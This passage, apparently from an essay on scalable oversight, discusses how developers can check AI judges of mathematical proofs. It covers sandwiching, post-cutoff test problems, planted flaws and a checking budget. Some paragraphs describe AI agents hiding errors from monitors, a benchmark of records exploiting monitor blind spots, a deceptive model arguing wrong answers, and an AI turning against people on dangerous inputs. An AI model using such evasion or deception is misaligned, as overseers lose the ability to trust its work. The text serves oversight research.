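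The premises about ICM have a different problem. Wen et al. showed that ICM can bring out a model's ability on familiar tasks. But in experiments by Canavan et al., the most natural pattern in a set of political statements seemed to be which political side they came from. ICM could therefore extend behaviour in the most natural way, as the argument requires, and still label the statements by the wrong property.

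### Why the stand-in needs checking too

When developers train a model on easy tasks and hope it will behave well on hard ones, they are using the easy tasks as a stand-in. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the example of a model that must design experiments to test whether another model is honest. People can't reliably judge such designs, so developers might instead train the model to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The two tasks seem closely related, and learning to predict the results could teach the model why other models behave as they do. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model could predict their results perfectly and still design poor experiments. To find out whether its designs were any good, the developers would have to judge them, which they were trying to avoid.

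The same paper suggests two possible solutions. The first is to understand generalization well enough to predict, without testing, which skills and habits will carry over. Current evidence is far from sufficient for this, since researchers still disagree about how much carries over between difficulty levels of ordinary exam questions. The second is to judge the hard task better, for example through debate. A developer who could do that might train on the hard task directly, but careful judgments can be too expensive to collect for thousands of training examples and still be affordable for a test.

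Researchers in most fields can rely on later work to expose their mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, but an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led the field to abandon the idea. A developer who wrongly concludes that a powerful AI system is safe may not get a chance to correct the mistake. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) makes a related distinction between safe inputs and dangerous inputs, on which an AI that turned against people could succeed. Carlsmith's plan starts with getting an AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, but the AI must also behave well on dangerous inputs, and nobody can safely test that first.

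### Partial checks

An overseer can still collect indirect evidence. The simplest way is to try something and see what happens, as when a programmer runs a piece of code. Leike calls this outcome-based evaluation and notes that it is unsuitable for questions such as whether an agent's actions will harm someone.

Researchers can also use experts as stand-ins for better overseers. They train or assist a model using only non-experts, then have experts judge the result. This is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. The proof-marking team could have mathematicians mark proofs outside their specialties, train a judge on those marks, and ask specialists to check its verdicts. If the judge corrects most of the non-specialists' mistakes, it may also correct some of the specialists' mistakes. But the method works only while better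 experts exist, and it would not reveal mistakes that the specialists share.

A model can also attempt problems that people solved after its training data ended. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests using completed research projects in this way, and including older models because more projects were completed after their data ended. The proof-marking team could use recent proofs that have a Lean version and recent manuscripts in which mathematicians later found a fatal gap. The judge must not have internet access, since it could look up the verdict. These problems were hard when researchers started on them, but all turned out to be within human reach, so they may be easier to judge than problems that remain open.

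The team can create other test cases by planting flaws in a proof of unknown quality, for example by removing a necessary condition from a lemma. Even if nobody knows whether the original was sound, the damaged version is almost certainly worse, so the judge should prefer the original. The rate at which the judge misses planted flaws can also help the team estimate how many real ones it has missed. Suppose the team plants 40 flaws and the judge finds 30 of them, along with 12 real flaws. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the judge has found about three quarters of them, so there were about 16 and about four remain.

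That assumption is the weak point, because people plant the kinds of mistake they can think of, while training a model against a judge leaves the kinds that the judge misses. Leike stresses that the choice of planted flaws matters a lot and that they are hard to make natural. A tougher version trains a second model to plant flaws that are as serious and as hard to notice as possible. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* proposes a similar contest over a whole body of research, in which one team has an AI agent hide errors and another uses AI to help look for them. Anthropic has published SLEIGHT-Bench, a collection of records that exploit the blind spots of AI monitors.

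Leike also described an OpenAI experiment in which an honest model tried to solve school arithmetic problems correctly, a deceptive model tried to solve them incorrectly, and both tried to convince a small model that they were right. The small model learned to tell them apart. As training went on, people who had only 45 seconds per solution judged the honest model's work more accurately and more quickly. Ordinary reinforcement learning for correct answers made people's judgments less accurate. Making its solutions clearer meant that the honest model solved fewer problems than it could have otherwise.

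These checks are most useful together and at several levels of difficulty. Suppose a judge trained on undergraduate proofs catches 95% of planted flaws in undergraduate work, 90% in graduate work and 80% in research proofs. The team should expect the judge to do worse on proofs that no specialist can follow. A steady 95% at all three levels would be better evidence for trusting the judge on harder proofs, though a new kind of flaw could still appear at the next level.

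### How much of the budget to spend on checks

There is no standard share of a budget for these checks, but by a rough estimate the proof-marking team could reasonably spend a fifth of its 1,000 hours on them. For example, it might divide the 200 hours as follows.

| Check | Hours |
|---|---|
| Specialists mark 40 research proofs, at 2.5 hours each | 100 |
| A model plants flaws in 160 proofs and an expert confirms each one, at 15 minutes each | 40 |
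| Experts prepare 40 proofs whose status became clear after the model's training data ended, at an hour each | 40 |
| Experts read the judge's reasons in cases it got wrong | 20 |

If the judge caught 80% of the planted flaws, a sample of 160 would measure its true catch rate to within about six percentage points either way. The 40 specialist marks would measure an error rate of 20% only to within about 12 points, which is enough to reveal a very unreliable judge but not to choose between two similar ones.

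In the budget model, cutting training spending from 1,000 to 800 raises the judge's error rate from 11.1% to 11.9% with easy labels, and from 14.1% to 16.9% with hard ones. The checks therefore add less than one percentage point to the error rate if the team trains on undergraduate proofs, which is also when it most needs them. The model assumes that a judge trained this way could never get its error rate on research proofs below 8%. If the true limit were 25%, the team couldn't tell from the undergraduate proofs, but it probably could from the specialist marks.

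A larger team can use a smaller share of its hours on test cases, because the number it needs depends on the precision it wants and hardly at all on how much training it does. The same 200 hours would be 5% of a total of 4,000. Long reinforcement learning requires more hours of testing, since the team has to repeat the checks as the model changes. The team should also set some test cases aside and never use them to choose between training methods. Each time it keeps the best-scoring version of a judge, it favours versions that happen to suit the cases used for scoring, and the score becomes a less reliable guide to how the judge will do on proofs that nobody can mark.
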